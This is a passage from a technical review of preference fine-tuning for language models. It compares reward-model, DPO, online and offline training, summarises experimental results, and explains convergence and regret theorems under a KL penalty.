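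A reward model also needs less data than an unrestricted preference model when a single reward function roughly fits the preferences. For 16 responses to a prompt, the reward model has to learn 15 differences in reward, while the preference model has to learn 120 probabilities, one for each pair. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that a more flexible model does not prevent overoptimisation.

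The case against a single reward is strongest when large groups disagree about matters of taste or values. In the circle, always answering A gives one group its favourite every time and another its least favourite. The equilibrium policy gives each group its favourite a third of the time and its least favourite equally often. If developers knew which group a user belonged to, they could do better than either policy by fitting a separate reward for each group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that apparent cycles arise from a mixture of several consistent rankings, which offers some support for this approach, at least for AI preferences.

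## Do staged methods beat one-shot methods given the same labels, and why?

Staged methods usually train better policies from the same labels, as long as those labels can train a fairly accurate reward model. In controlled tests on dialogue and summarisation, policies that learned from their own fresh answers mostly beat policies that learned only from the original pairs. One reason is that a separate reward model learns more from a set of labels than a DPO policy does. Another is that the reward model scores the answers the policy currently gives. On some tasks one-shot training does just as well, and it does much better when the reward model is poor.

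### When the reward model brings extra information

Many comparisons give the staged method more information about preferences. Suppose offline DPO trains on 60,000 human comparisons, while iterative DPO labels its new answers with a reward model trained on a million. The iterative policy learns indirectly from the million, and would probably win even if staging did nothing. Dong and colleagues used a reward model trained on a mixture of public preference datasets, and Tsai and colleagues had GPT-4o score every new answer. Lanchantin and colleagues came closer to a fair test, because they used the same frozen reward model to label pairs for open-ended instructions in both offline and online training, but only the online runs kept getting scores for new answers.

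Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) found in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* that the choice of reward model can matter more than the choice between online and offline training. To label data cheaply, they fine-tuned a small language model on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, had it label the remaining pairs, and trained a larger policy on the results. Their version of DPO weights each pair by 2σ(d) − 1, where d is the difference between the small model's rewards for the two answers. The weight is 0 when the rewards are equal, 0.46 when they differ by 1, and 0.76 when they differ by 2.

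They then used the small model as the judge in online DPO and compared it with an external reward model. The table shows how often another reward model scored a 3-billion-parameter policy's answers higher than the SFT policy's. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

| Training | Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
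|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Outside reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Online DPO, weighted | Small model | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Offline DPO, weighted | Small model | 61.3% | 56.6% |

When the same small model supplied the labels, offline training beat online training on both datasets, although the first and last rows alone would suggest that online training was far better. With those labels, the online policy's summaries scored below the SFT policy's more often than above. Both judges had about half a billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference between them. The weights do not explain it either, since online training without them gave 56.3% and 44.1%. The offline figures may be too low, because they match the paper's results for a different policy with 13 billion parameters, and elsewhere the paper gives 73.3% and 62.7% for the 3-billion-parameter policy.

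Afzali and colleagues think the small model failed online because it had learned from the dataset's pairs, and the policy's new answers were unlike them.

### The same labels for online and offline training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes a fairer comparison. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabelled the pairs in four public datasets. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online method first used the same labels to train a preference model of the same size as the policy. This preference model then judged pairs of answers that the policy wrote during training. Both methods used the IPO loss and kept the SFT policy as the reference. The gold model also judged the trained policies against a fixed opponent, which was trained online with the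 gold model as the judge.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL from the SFT policy, so a weaker penalty alone could not give either method an advantage. Both methods eventually overoptimised, but online training generally gave the better policy at a given KL, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Offline training did worse despite more tuning, with results pooled from runs at several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while online training used one setting throughout.

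The gap might arise because online training sees a greater variety of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, along with the preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on them in random order worked little better than training on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. So on most tasks the order of the answers mattered, not only which answers were in the data. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that refreshing the sampling policy every 100 updates can work about as well as refreshing it after each one.

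Higher-quality answers did not help either. The final online policy wrote both answers in each pair, and the gold model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT policy, although the policy that wrote them was far better. Widening the difference in quality, by pairing an answer from an early online policy with one from a late online policy, did not solve the problem. The datasets that worked best had at least one answer per pair from the SFT policy, where offline training starts. Apparently, comparing two answers that a policy would almost never give does little to improve the answers it does give.

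Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but still wrote better answers. The offline policies' weaker answers are therefore not explained by a poorer ability to tell good answers from bad. Among offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate.

A policy can learn to rank a pair without becoming more likely to give the better answer. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.010, and training lowers the winner to 0.005 and the loser to 0.001. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but 0.014 of probability has moved to answers that nobody labelled. Tang and colleagues found that the winning answers in the dataset became less likely in every run, and most in offline runs. Online training can correct this because, if the probability moves to a bad answer, the policy soon produces that answer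 and the preference model can mark it down.

The loss function explained some of the gap. In one test, the policy was trained only to imitate the winner of each pair, so the loss did not directly lower the loser's probability. Online training still led on two of three tasks, but offline training was slightly ahead on Chatbot Arena at large KL. Training on the shuffled data from online runs also worked about as well as online training. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly with larger policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

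### Why fresh answers can help without new information

Online training's advantage is puzzling because a frozen preference model's labels on fresh answers add no new information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) connects this puzzle to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data can lose information about the source but never add any.

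They also prove that the two methods give the same policy if optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. Every reward function is some policy's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and optimising it with the same reference and β returns that policy. Fitting a reward to the labels is therefore equivalent to fitting a policy to them with the DPO loss, and RL on the best-fitting reward leads to a policy that DPO could have found directly. More labels or better coverage would not change this. If no pair contains answer C, for example, the labels determine neither its reward nor its probability under DPO.

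Swamy and colleagues also found the gap in practice when they trained open Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both methods so that the optimiser could not explain the difference. They trained the reward model from the same SFT policy and on the same human labels as offline DPO. For what they call online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and made a new pair from the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. They drew all the samples in one large batch, so the method is closer to a single stage than to continuous training. With the same starting policy and the same number of gradient steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge.

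A further round, starting from the offline DPO policy, improved on that policy more than a second pass over the original data did. This gain is harder to interpret because the extra round used the offline DPO policy as its reference, and moving the reference weakens the overall KL penalty.

The tests gave little support to several explanations. Extra samples might make the optimisation easier, even if the original data already determine the solution, but nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate. Offline DPO might also fail to stay near the reference policy, as Song and colleagues' coverage results suggest. That may contribute, but both methods in these tests used the same loss and the same form of penalty.

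Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model needs to learn only that a good route reaches the goal without crossing a wall. A policy has to learn which way to turn at every point, which takes far more comparisons. A limited number of labels may therefore be enough to learn a good reward function but not to learn the matching policy directly. RL then turns the reward into a policy, which takes computation but no more labels. Offline DPO has to find the policy directly, among a much larger set of candidates.

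If this is right, the gap should close on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing. In a test with two-word summaries, online training gained at most about 1 percentage point. A second test replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A model that can predict this score exactly must know the reference, and can then easily write a high-scoring summary. Online training gained nothing in this test. But the ROUGE-L result also fits a simpler explanation, that a reward model gives poor labels when it cannot predict the reference, whether or not judging is simpler than writing.

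### Separating the reward model from the fresh answers

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, measured how much the reward model contributes without fresh answers. They took about 4,700 single-turn training prompts from HH-RLHF and relabelled the answer pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Offline DPO trained Pythia policies of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters directly on these labels. Iterative DPO started from the same SFT policy but first used the labels to train a reward model. In each of three iterations, it then took a third of the prompts, sampled eight answers to each, and ran DPO on the answers the learned reward model ranked best and worst.

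Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both policy sizes. With the larger policy, its win rate was 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. Each figure averages the win rates against the SFT policy's answers and against the dataset's preferred answers. Iterative DPO was ahead only after its last iteration. Its win rates after the first two were 41.2% and 61.8%, but it had not yet used all the prompts by then.

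Zhang and colleagues then brought the reward model into offline training. Their method, DP3O, keeps the original pairs but replaces each label with a probability. If p̂ is the reward model's probability that the recorded winner is better, the policy trains towards

α + (1 − α)·p̂

With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with α = 0 the reward model's probability replaces the label completely. Suppose the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, so that p̂ = 0.73. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the policy's own probability for this pair towards 1, even if the win was partly luck. With α = 0, the target is 0.73, and training lowers the policy's probability if it rises above that.

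The table shows the larger policy's win rates for each combination of answers and labels. In the first row, the labels for the new answers come from the policy's implicit reward.

| Preference signal | Original pairs | New answers, three iterations |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
| Reward model picks winner and loser | – | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |
| Reward model gives probabilities | 68.0% (DP3O) | 74.3% |

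Both the reward model and the new answers helped. DP3O sampled no new answers and still achieved about half of iterative DPO's gain over DPO, with 42% less training time (1.55 hours instead of 2.67). New answers raised the win rate by 3.5 points without a separate reward model and by 6.3 points with the reward model's probabilities. These methods were compared at the same β, whereas Tang and colleagues compared methods at the same KL. Some of the iterative policies may therefore have scored higher because they moved further from the SFT policy.

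The reward model also learned the preferences better than the DPO policy. Its predictions on held-out pairs were closer to the gold probabilities, and it was better at identifying the best and worst of up to 16 answers. Afzali and colleagues saw a similar difference with human labels. Small models trained as reward models matched the human label on 64.8% of pairs on average, compared with 53.8% for those trained with DPO. Swamy and colleagues also found that reward models did better than DPO models on summaries.

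One reason may be that DPO fits noise more easily. A reward model outputs a single number for the whole answer, while a DPO policy's implicit reward adds up a log ratio for every token. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, DPO learned them almost perfectly in three passes, and the reward model did no better than guessing. Their theory points the same way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the best-fitting preference model is at most

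2 · log(N/δ) / n

where N is the number of candidate models and n is the number of labels. A more flexible family therefore needs more labels. Neural networks are not a finite list of candidates, though, so the experiment with random labels is stronger evidence than the bound.

These results are consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that ranking accuracy did not predict how well a policy wrote, because they measured how well each policy ranked pairs and did not vary the accuracy of the model that labelled the fresh answers. Their shuffled data also show that a separate reward model cannot be the whole explanation. The preference model labelled those pairs, exactly as in online training, yet offline training on them still fell short on most tasks. Swamy and colleagues point out that samples from the current policy are unnecessary in principle, because one could calculate the optimal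 policy from the reward model alone. That calculation is infeasible for a real language model, and sampling from the current policy seems to be an effective substitute.

### When one-shot training keeps up

Fresh answers add less when the original data already include the best ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that online training helped when the reward model's highest-scoring answers lay outside the offline data, but had no clear advantage when they lay within it. In the three-response example, fewer than one in ten pairs sampled from the SFT policy include C, so a later stage can add a lot. It would add less if the original dataset already had plenty of comparisons involving C.

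The source of the original pairs matters too. The human-labelled summaries in Swamy and colleagues' main experiment came from a variety of policies. When the researchers replaced them with pairs written by the SFT policy and labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO from the SFT policy only matched offline DPO. Both methods were now learning from the SFT policy's answers, and the reward model could at best reproduce GPT-4o's labels. A further round from the offline DPO policy still helped. Some of the benefit of a first stage may therefore come from training on the policy's own answers, which one-shot training can also do if developers collect labels on those answers from the start.

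DP3O came closer to iterative training on the larger Mistral 7B than on Pythia. Zhang and colleagues report that, on Mistral, it performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the time.

Noisy labels can reverse the ranking. Zhang and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random before training and measured the same average win rate.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
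|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

Flipping a share ε of the labels shrinks every preference's distance from 50–50 to 1 − 2ε of its original size. With 45% of labels flipped, only a tenth remains, and detecting it takes roughly 100 times as many labels. The reward model trained on these labels was poor, and iterative DPO got worse with every iteration. By the end, its answers beat the SFT policy's only 17% of the time. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers probably added to the decline, because extreme scores often have the largest errors. DP3O did better because an uncertain reward model gives probabilities near one half, which hardly change the policy.

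This may also help explain why online training failed with Afzali and colleagues' small model. The model agreed with human labels on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, measured on the dataset's own answers, before the policy began producing different ones. Human labels are inconsistent, so this figure is not directly comparable with the flip rates in the table. Tang and colleagues' preference model also became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, but it remained more accurate than the policies, and online training still performed better.

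## What do the theorems say about speed of convergence?

When the KL penalty keeps a policy near a fixed reference, theorems now guarantee much faster learning than they did in 2023, even for simple methods that don't deliberately explore. But one-shot training gets much of the same speed-up, so the speed-up alone is not a reason to train in stages. The clearest theoretical advantage of staging is that each batch of labels can improve the coverage of the next. Many of the bounds grow exponentially as β shrinks, which makes them too loose to predict anything at the values developers use.

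"Speed" can mean the number of optimisation steps a method needs when the gradient of its loss is known exactly, as if every pair had infinitely many labels. It can also mean the number of labels the method needs when each label is noisy.

### Optimisation steps with exact gradients

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study the first kind of speed. Their policy is a table with one adjustable number per response, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Training starts at the SFT policy, which also remains the reference throughout. They follow the error in the policy's implicit reward r̂ for each pair of responses:

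δ(y,y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] − [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)]

When every δ is zero, the policy is the optimum π*. If training pairs are sampled uniformly from all the responses, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This is linear convergence, in which each step adds about the same number of correct digits. Shi and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling cannot, in general, converge faster than linearly. With a sampler guided by the current policy, the bound falls to 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is quadratic convergence, in which each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. A sampler guided by the true rewards, which are not available during training, has a slightly lower bound of 0.5^(2^T − 1).

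The table compares these bounds with the actual error between C and A in the three-response example, with the rewards halved to 0, 0.5 and 1 so that they fit the assumptions.

| Steps | Uniform, bound | Uniform, example | Policy-guided, bound | Policy-guided, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.057 | 0.611 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.0088 | 0.228 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.0014 | 0.032 | 0.00000005 |

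The difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The DPO gradient depends on the gap between the true win probability and the one the policy implies. If the policy's implied reward difference is off by a small amount δ, this gap is about σ′·δ, where σ′ is the slope of the curve. The slope is 0.25 when two responses are equally good and 0.20 when their rewards differ by one point. The same error therefore produces a weaker correction on the pair with unequal rewards, and no single step size suits both pairs.

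The guided samplers compensate by drawing lopsided pairs more often, in proportion to 1/σ′. The formula for the slope shows how to do this:

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z)

The sampler draws each pair in proportion to 2 + e^(r(y)−r(y′)) + e^(r(y′)−r(y)). Uniform pairs supply the 2, and pairs with one response drawn in proportion to e^r and the other in proportion to e^(−r) supply the rest. The policy-guided sampler uses r̂ in place of r. A pair whose rewards differ by one point is then drawn 1.27 times as often as a pair with equal rewards, and every error enters the update with the same weight. When we add up the updates for y and y′ over all n responses, the other responses cancel and leave n times the pair's error, δ(y,y′). A step size of 1/(β²n) removes this error exactly, so only terms in δ² remain. The bounds contain no β because the step size grows as β shrinks.

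The guided samplers lose quadratic convergence when the gradient estimates are noisy. If the noise has scale s, with s below 1/576, they are guaranteed to converge linearly to a typical error of at most 14s, in about log(1/s) steps. Noise of 0.001 can thus leave an error of 0.014. The policy-guided sampler must also discard some pairs whose implicit rewards differ by more than 1. Shi and colleagues leave open how noise affects uniform sampling.

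A language model cannot sample uniformly from all possible texts, so Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one that favours likely responses. With this replacement, offline DPO on the reference policy's samples and plain on-policy DPO both correspond to the slower, uniform case. Pairing the best and worst of several samples, as Dong and colleagues did, is closer to the reward-guided part of the mixture.

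Their experimental results do not match this division. Each method ran for three iterations, and the same gold reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results. On a set of safety prompts, offline sampling won 73.3% of comparisons with the reference model, on-policy sampling 78.3% and the guided sampler 80.7%. On a second set of prompts the figures were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%, and the last two differ by less than the variation between random seeds. Moving from offline to on-policy sampling helped more than guiding the sampler, although the theory puts offline and on-policy sampling in the same class. The number of optimisation steps therefore probably explains little of the practical benefit of training in stages.

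### Labels needed offline and online

When labels are limited, the usual measure of success is the shortfall, J(π*) − J(π), the amount by which a policy falls below the best possible value of the KL-regularised objective. The theorems give the number of labels needed to bring the shortfall below some ε.

Xiong and colleagues gave the first such guarantees for this objective. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response. The second assumption does not hold for neural networks, but it makes uncertainty easy to calculate. The difference in reward between two responses is uncertain if few labelled pairs differ in the same features.

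The guarantee for one-shot training relies on pessimism, which means lowering each estimated reward by a margin for its uncertainty. The trained policy then falls short of any comparison policy by at most twice the margin for the features that the comparison policy favours. This shortfall is small if the dataset covers those features well, but otherwise the guarantee is weak, and more labels of the same kind improve it only slowly.

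In the hybrid setting, the learner starts with an existing dataset and adds labels in batches. Each new pair has one response from the best policy so far and one from the reference policy. The guarantee still depends on how well the original data cover the difference between the optimal policy and the reference. But the new responses increasingly resemble those of the optimal policy, so coverage should improve.

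The online setting removes the need for good initial data. The second response in each pair comes from an exploring policy like Ye and colleagues' enhancer, with a limit on how far it may stray from the main policy. At least one of the resulting policies then has a shortfall of about ε after a number of labels of order

d²/(γ²ε²)

where γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward B that the model allows. Halving ε takes four times as many labels. The factor 1/γ² is about 26 for B = 1 but about 23,000 for B = 5, because near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a reward difference. The number of batches T must also satisfy T ≥ d·log T, which for only ten features means about 36. Meta's Llama procedures had five and six.

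The leading term in this bound has no β. The proof includes the KL penalty but does not use it to improve the rate, which is 1/ε², the same as for ordinary reward maximisation.

Xiong and colleagues also show how stages can save computation when there are no new labels. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 1 point more than a typical one, and β = 0.1. Rejection sampling can draw from the optimal policy by generating answers from the SFT policy and randomly discarding most of the low-scoring ones, but it would keep only about one answer in 22,000. If β instead falls gradually to 0.1, moving the target policy to the optimum in 11 stages, each stage keeps more than one answer in three. However, every stage needs a policy trained to match the previous target.

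### What coverage can and cannot guarantee

Song and colleagues study a narrower case of online training, ordinary RLHF with a frozen reward model. Their theorems therefore cover training on new samples from the policy, but not on new preference labels. The proofs assume bounded rewards and a fixed reference policy.

RLHF, unlike DPO, only needs data that covers policies near the reference. Song and colleagues also show that a DPO policy can end up infinitely far from the reference in KL, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises KL. RLHF avoids this because it measures the KL on the policy's own samples. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy is at most R/β nats from the reference, so a larger β shrinks the region the data must cover.

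The earlier caveat about rare responses still applies, because a policy only about 1 nat from the reference could give some response 10% of the time while the reference gives it 22,000 times less often. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that these probability ratios stay moderate within the permitted distance. Their practical proposal, HyPO, trains on the original pairs with the DPO loss and uses fresh, unlabelled samples to penalise KL divergence from the reference. It beat DPO on summarisation and general chat benchmarks.

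### Paying the policy to explore

Updating the sampling policy between batches does not help if that policy almost never gives the best answer. Suppose β = 0.1 and a prompt has two possible responses, one with a reward one point higher than the other, but the SFT policy gives the better one only once in 22,000 samples. The optimal policy would give it half the time. A learner that samples both responses from its current policy would need about 11,000 pairs, on average, before the better response appeared. Until then, every pair would contain the worse response twice, so there would be no preference to learn from.

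*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) deals with this by adding a term to the DPO loss that makes the policy optimistic about untested responses. The method, XPO, becomes ordinary iterative DPO when this term has zero weight. It keeps the reference policy fixed and does not assume that the starting data cover the optimal policy. The number of labels it needs still grows as 1/ε², with no β in the leading term.

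In a first experiment, XPO used the same starting model, prompts and preference model as Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO. It beat the version without the exploration term on chat benchmarks and roughly matched Dong and colleagues' final model with a quarter of the data. The two procedures also choose their pairs differently, so the exploration term may not explain all of the reduction in data.

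### Why the KL penalty allows logarithmic regret

Regret, as in the mirror-descent bound, adds up a shortfall over the whole of training. Here it is the shortfall on the KL-regularised objective:

Regret(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T

If regret grows in proportion to T, the policy is not improving. In ordinary reward maximisation, a good learner's regret grows as √T. With a KL penalty, regret can grow as slowly as log T.

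The reason is that, with the penalty, a small error in the reward shifts the probabilities only slightly from their best values. Performance is flat near its maximum, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. In the three-response example with β = 1, overrating B by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0012, and overrating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.0049, about four times as much. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on one response, so slightly misjudging two close responses can make it choose the wrong one every time and lose the whole difference in reward between them.

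The error in an estimated reward typically falls as 1/√t with the number of labels t. Over T rounds, a shortfall proportional to the error adds up to about 2√T, while one proportional to the squared error adds up to about log T.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into the first logarithmic bound that assumes nothing about coverage. Their algorithm raises each estimated reward by a bonus for uncertainty, so that with high probability it never underrates a response. It then samples from the optimal policy for these raised rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

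(1/β) · d_E · log(N·T/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference is fixed, and the learner sees noisy scores for single responses. Zhao and colleagues expect the result to extend to preferences by known techniques.

The quantity d_E is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new responses can have rewards that past data leave uncertain. A new response's reward is uncertain when two candidate reward functions nearly agree on all past data but disagree strongly about that response. For each pair of candidates, we divide their disagreement about the response by the square root of a small constant plus their summed squared disagreement on past data. The response's uncertainty is the largest of these ratios. The eluder dimension is the sum of the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, over the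 worst possible sequence of responses. For a reward built from d features, it is roughly d up to a logarithmic factor. If each response's reward were unrelated to all the others, past data would not help predict the reward of any new response, and the dimension would be about as large as the number of responses.

The bound on the number of observations grows as 1/(βε), whereas the older bounds grow as 1/ε². For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The newer rate is better only when the target error ε is smaller than β.

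### Greedy sampling is enough

Uncertainty bonuses are hard to compute for a neural network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can leave them out. The algorithm fits the reward to all the preference labels so far and computes the optimal policy for that reward. Each new pair has one response from this policy and one from the fixed reference policy.

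Greedy methods usually fail in RL because they can abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then e^(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does the normalising constant Z. Whatever reward the learner fits, the resulting policy therefore satisfies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β)

Every response keeps some minimum share of its probability under the reference policy, so the learner never stops testing it altogether. With β = 1, a response can become at most 2.7 times rarer than under the reference. With β = 0.1, it can become 22,000 times rarer, so the minimum offers little protection. This factor, e^(1/β), also appears in the regret bound, which is of order e^(1/β)·d_E·log(N·T/δ) if we ignore other factors of β. A similar bound holds when no single reward fits the preferences and the goal is the equilibrium of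 the preference game.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension as well. Any two policies that the algorithm might use give a response probabilities within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other. A reward function that fits the responses of all earlier policies must therefore also fit those of the current one, up to that factor. The total error on past data stays below a constant times log(N·T/δ), so the squared error at round t is at most about e^(2/β)/(t − 1) times that amount. Adding this up over the rounds gives a regret of order

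(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(N·T/δ)

for Bradley-Terry preferences. The complexity of the reward functions now matters only through the logarithm of their number.

Greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2/β)·log T is smaller than the eluder dimension d_E. Over 5,000 rounds with β = 1, d_E would have to exceed 63, which it could easily do for a flexible reward model. With β = 0.1, it would have to exceed 4 billion. Since the shortfall in one round is at most 2, the greedy bound at β = 0.1 is also larger than the worst possible regret until training has used many billions of labels. Llama 3 and the model of Dong and colleagues were both trained with β = 0.1, and their rewards probably ranged over more than one point, which would make the exponent even larger.

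Small simulations are consistent with this trade-off. Wang and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with three prompts, three responses to each, and values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at high and moderate β, but the method with bonuses had lower regret as β became small. Wu and colleagues, using six responses and β = 1, found that both kinds of method slowed down in the same way, with slightly higher regret for greedy sampling.

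Wu and colleagues also analysed greedy training on a fixed dataset. The number of labels it needs also grows as 1/ε, multiplied by a coverage factor and by e^(2/β)/β. The coverage factor is 1 if the reference policy supplied the pairs. One-shot and online training therefore improve at the same rate in 1/ε, and any advantage from collecting data in stages has to come from the other factors.

### Coverage that improves from stage to stage

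Kim and colleagues look for that advantage in coverage. Most earlier theory treats the starting policy's coverage as a fixed limitation, but they track how the sampling policy's coverage changes during training. They study plain on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy generates both responses in each pair, and the learner fits a new policy to that round's labels alone, with the SFT policy as the reference.

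A rough estimate of the rewards is enough to start the process. In the three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives C 4.2 times as often as the SFT policy does. Suppose the first batch of labels recovers only half of each reward difference. The new policy then gives C 11% of the time, and the optimal policy gives C only 1.9 times as often as the new one. The next batch contains twice as many comparisons of C with another response, so it gives a better estimate of C's reward, which improves the policy and the coverage again.

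The theorem needs Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. It also needs the optimal policy to give varied enough responses for the labels to reveal the effect of every feature. Let C* be the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within the allowed distance of it. If each batch is larger than a threshold set by C*, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, and the total number of labels is of order

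C* · log(1/ε)

A learner restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs at least C*/ε² of them in the worst case, where ε is the error in the policy's parameters. The shortfall grows with the square of that error, so this lower bound is consistent with the 1/ε rate from Wu and colleagues, where ε is the shortfall.

The logarithmic rate cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors at a fixed batch size. Each new policy depends only on the latest batch, and n noisy labels cannot give an estimate of a reward difference much more precise than 1/√n, however well chosen the pairs are. Convergence is fast while poor coverage is the main obstacle. After that, reducing the error further requires larger batches.

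A smaller β raises C*, because it lets the optimal policy move further from the SFT policy. At worst, C* grows exponentially with 1/β, so the first batch may have to be enormous. The same difficulty arose in the example with two responses, where the better one rarely appeared. Updating the policy helps only once the first batch contains useful information.

Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that avoids the dependence on C*. Before training, it chooses a set of pairs whose features together reveal as much as possible about the reward, then mixes these with samples from the policy. This version converges in two rounds, so a carefully chosen first dataset can replace most of the later stages, at least when the relevant features are known in advance.

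### The same bounds side by side

All the theorems in the table keep a fixed reference.

| Result | Learner sees | Explores on purpose? | Bound, up to constants | Effect of a smaller β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, policy-guided | Exact gradients | Yes, through the sampler | Error 0.611^(2^T − 1) after T steps | None, if the step size grows as 1/β² |
| Xiong and colleagues, online | Preferences | Yes | d²/(γ²ε²) labels | None in the leading term |
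| Zhao and colleagues | Scores | Yes | Regret d_E·log(N·T/δ)/β | Grows as 1/β |
| Wu and colleagues | Preferences | No | Regret e^(1/β)·d_E·log(N·T/δ) | Exponential growth |
| Wang and colleagues | Preferences or scores | No | Regret e^(2/β)·log T·log(N·T/δ)/β | Exponential growth |
| Kim and colleagues | Preferences | No | C*·log(1/ε) labels | Up to exponential growth, through C* |

Moving the reference would change the proofs as well as the target. The argument for greedy sampling, for example, weakens with each stage. After K stages with a moving reference, a response can be up to e^(K/β) times rarer than under the SFT policy. With β = 1, this factor can reach about 55 after four stages, compared with 2.7 for a fixed reference, so the learner could undersample a good response for much longer.

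The earlier results from Huang and colleagues and from Shu and colleagues cover a moving reference, but they take the reward as given and measure speed by the number of stages. They do not account for the labels needed to learn the reward, so they cannot show whether moving the reference produces a better policy from the same set of preference labels.

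## How many preference labels does staging save in practice?

In one 2026 experiment, a policy that learned continuously from its own answers needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one-shot training on 200,000. The method also involved careful selection of which answers to compare and a fix for unstable training, so staging accounts for only part of the saving. Smaller experiments suggest that a second stage brings much of the benefit and that each later stage adds less.

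### Four methods in one experiment

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on about 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64, with one labelled pair per prompt. The labels came from a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences. The researchers compared four methods by their win rate against the SFT policy.

Offline RLHF collected every label on the SFT policy's answers, then trained the reward model and the policy once. Periodic RLHF updated both after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, and used the new policy to generate the next answers. A full run had about eight stages. Online RLHF updated both after every batch. The guided method, called information-directed exploration, was also online but chose which pairs to label by how informative they were likely to be for the reward model.

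Each cycle of online RLHF went as follows.

1. Sample 16 answers to each of 64 prompts from the current policy, and have the simulator compare two of them, picked at random.
2. Update the reward model on the 64 choices.
3. Update the policy with a variant of REINFORCE, using two pairs per prompt: the labelled pair, and the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest.
4. Sample 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts, and update the policy again on the two highest- and two lowest-scoring answers, without any new labels.

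The policy updates penalise KL divergence from an anchor, which is a moving average of the policy's earlier weights. The anchor trails the policy, so the penalty discourages sudden changes but allows a slow drift away from the SFT policy. Two methods that use the same number of labels can therefore end at different distances from the SFT policy, and the main comparison does not adjust for that.

### How the guided method chooses pairs

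The guided method estimates its reward model's uncertainty from the disagreement among 100 versions of the reward function. Each version adds the outputs of two small networks to the ordinary reward, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained. Training on the labels brings the versions into agreement on answers like those already compared, but the random networks still make them differ on unfamiliar answers. The extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

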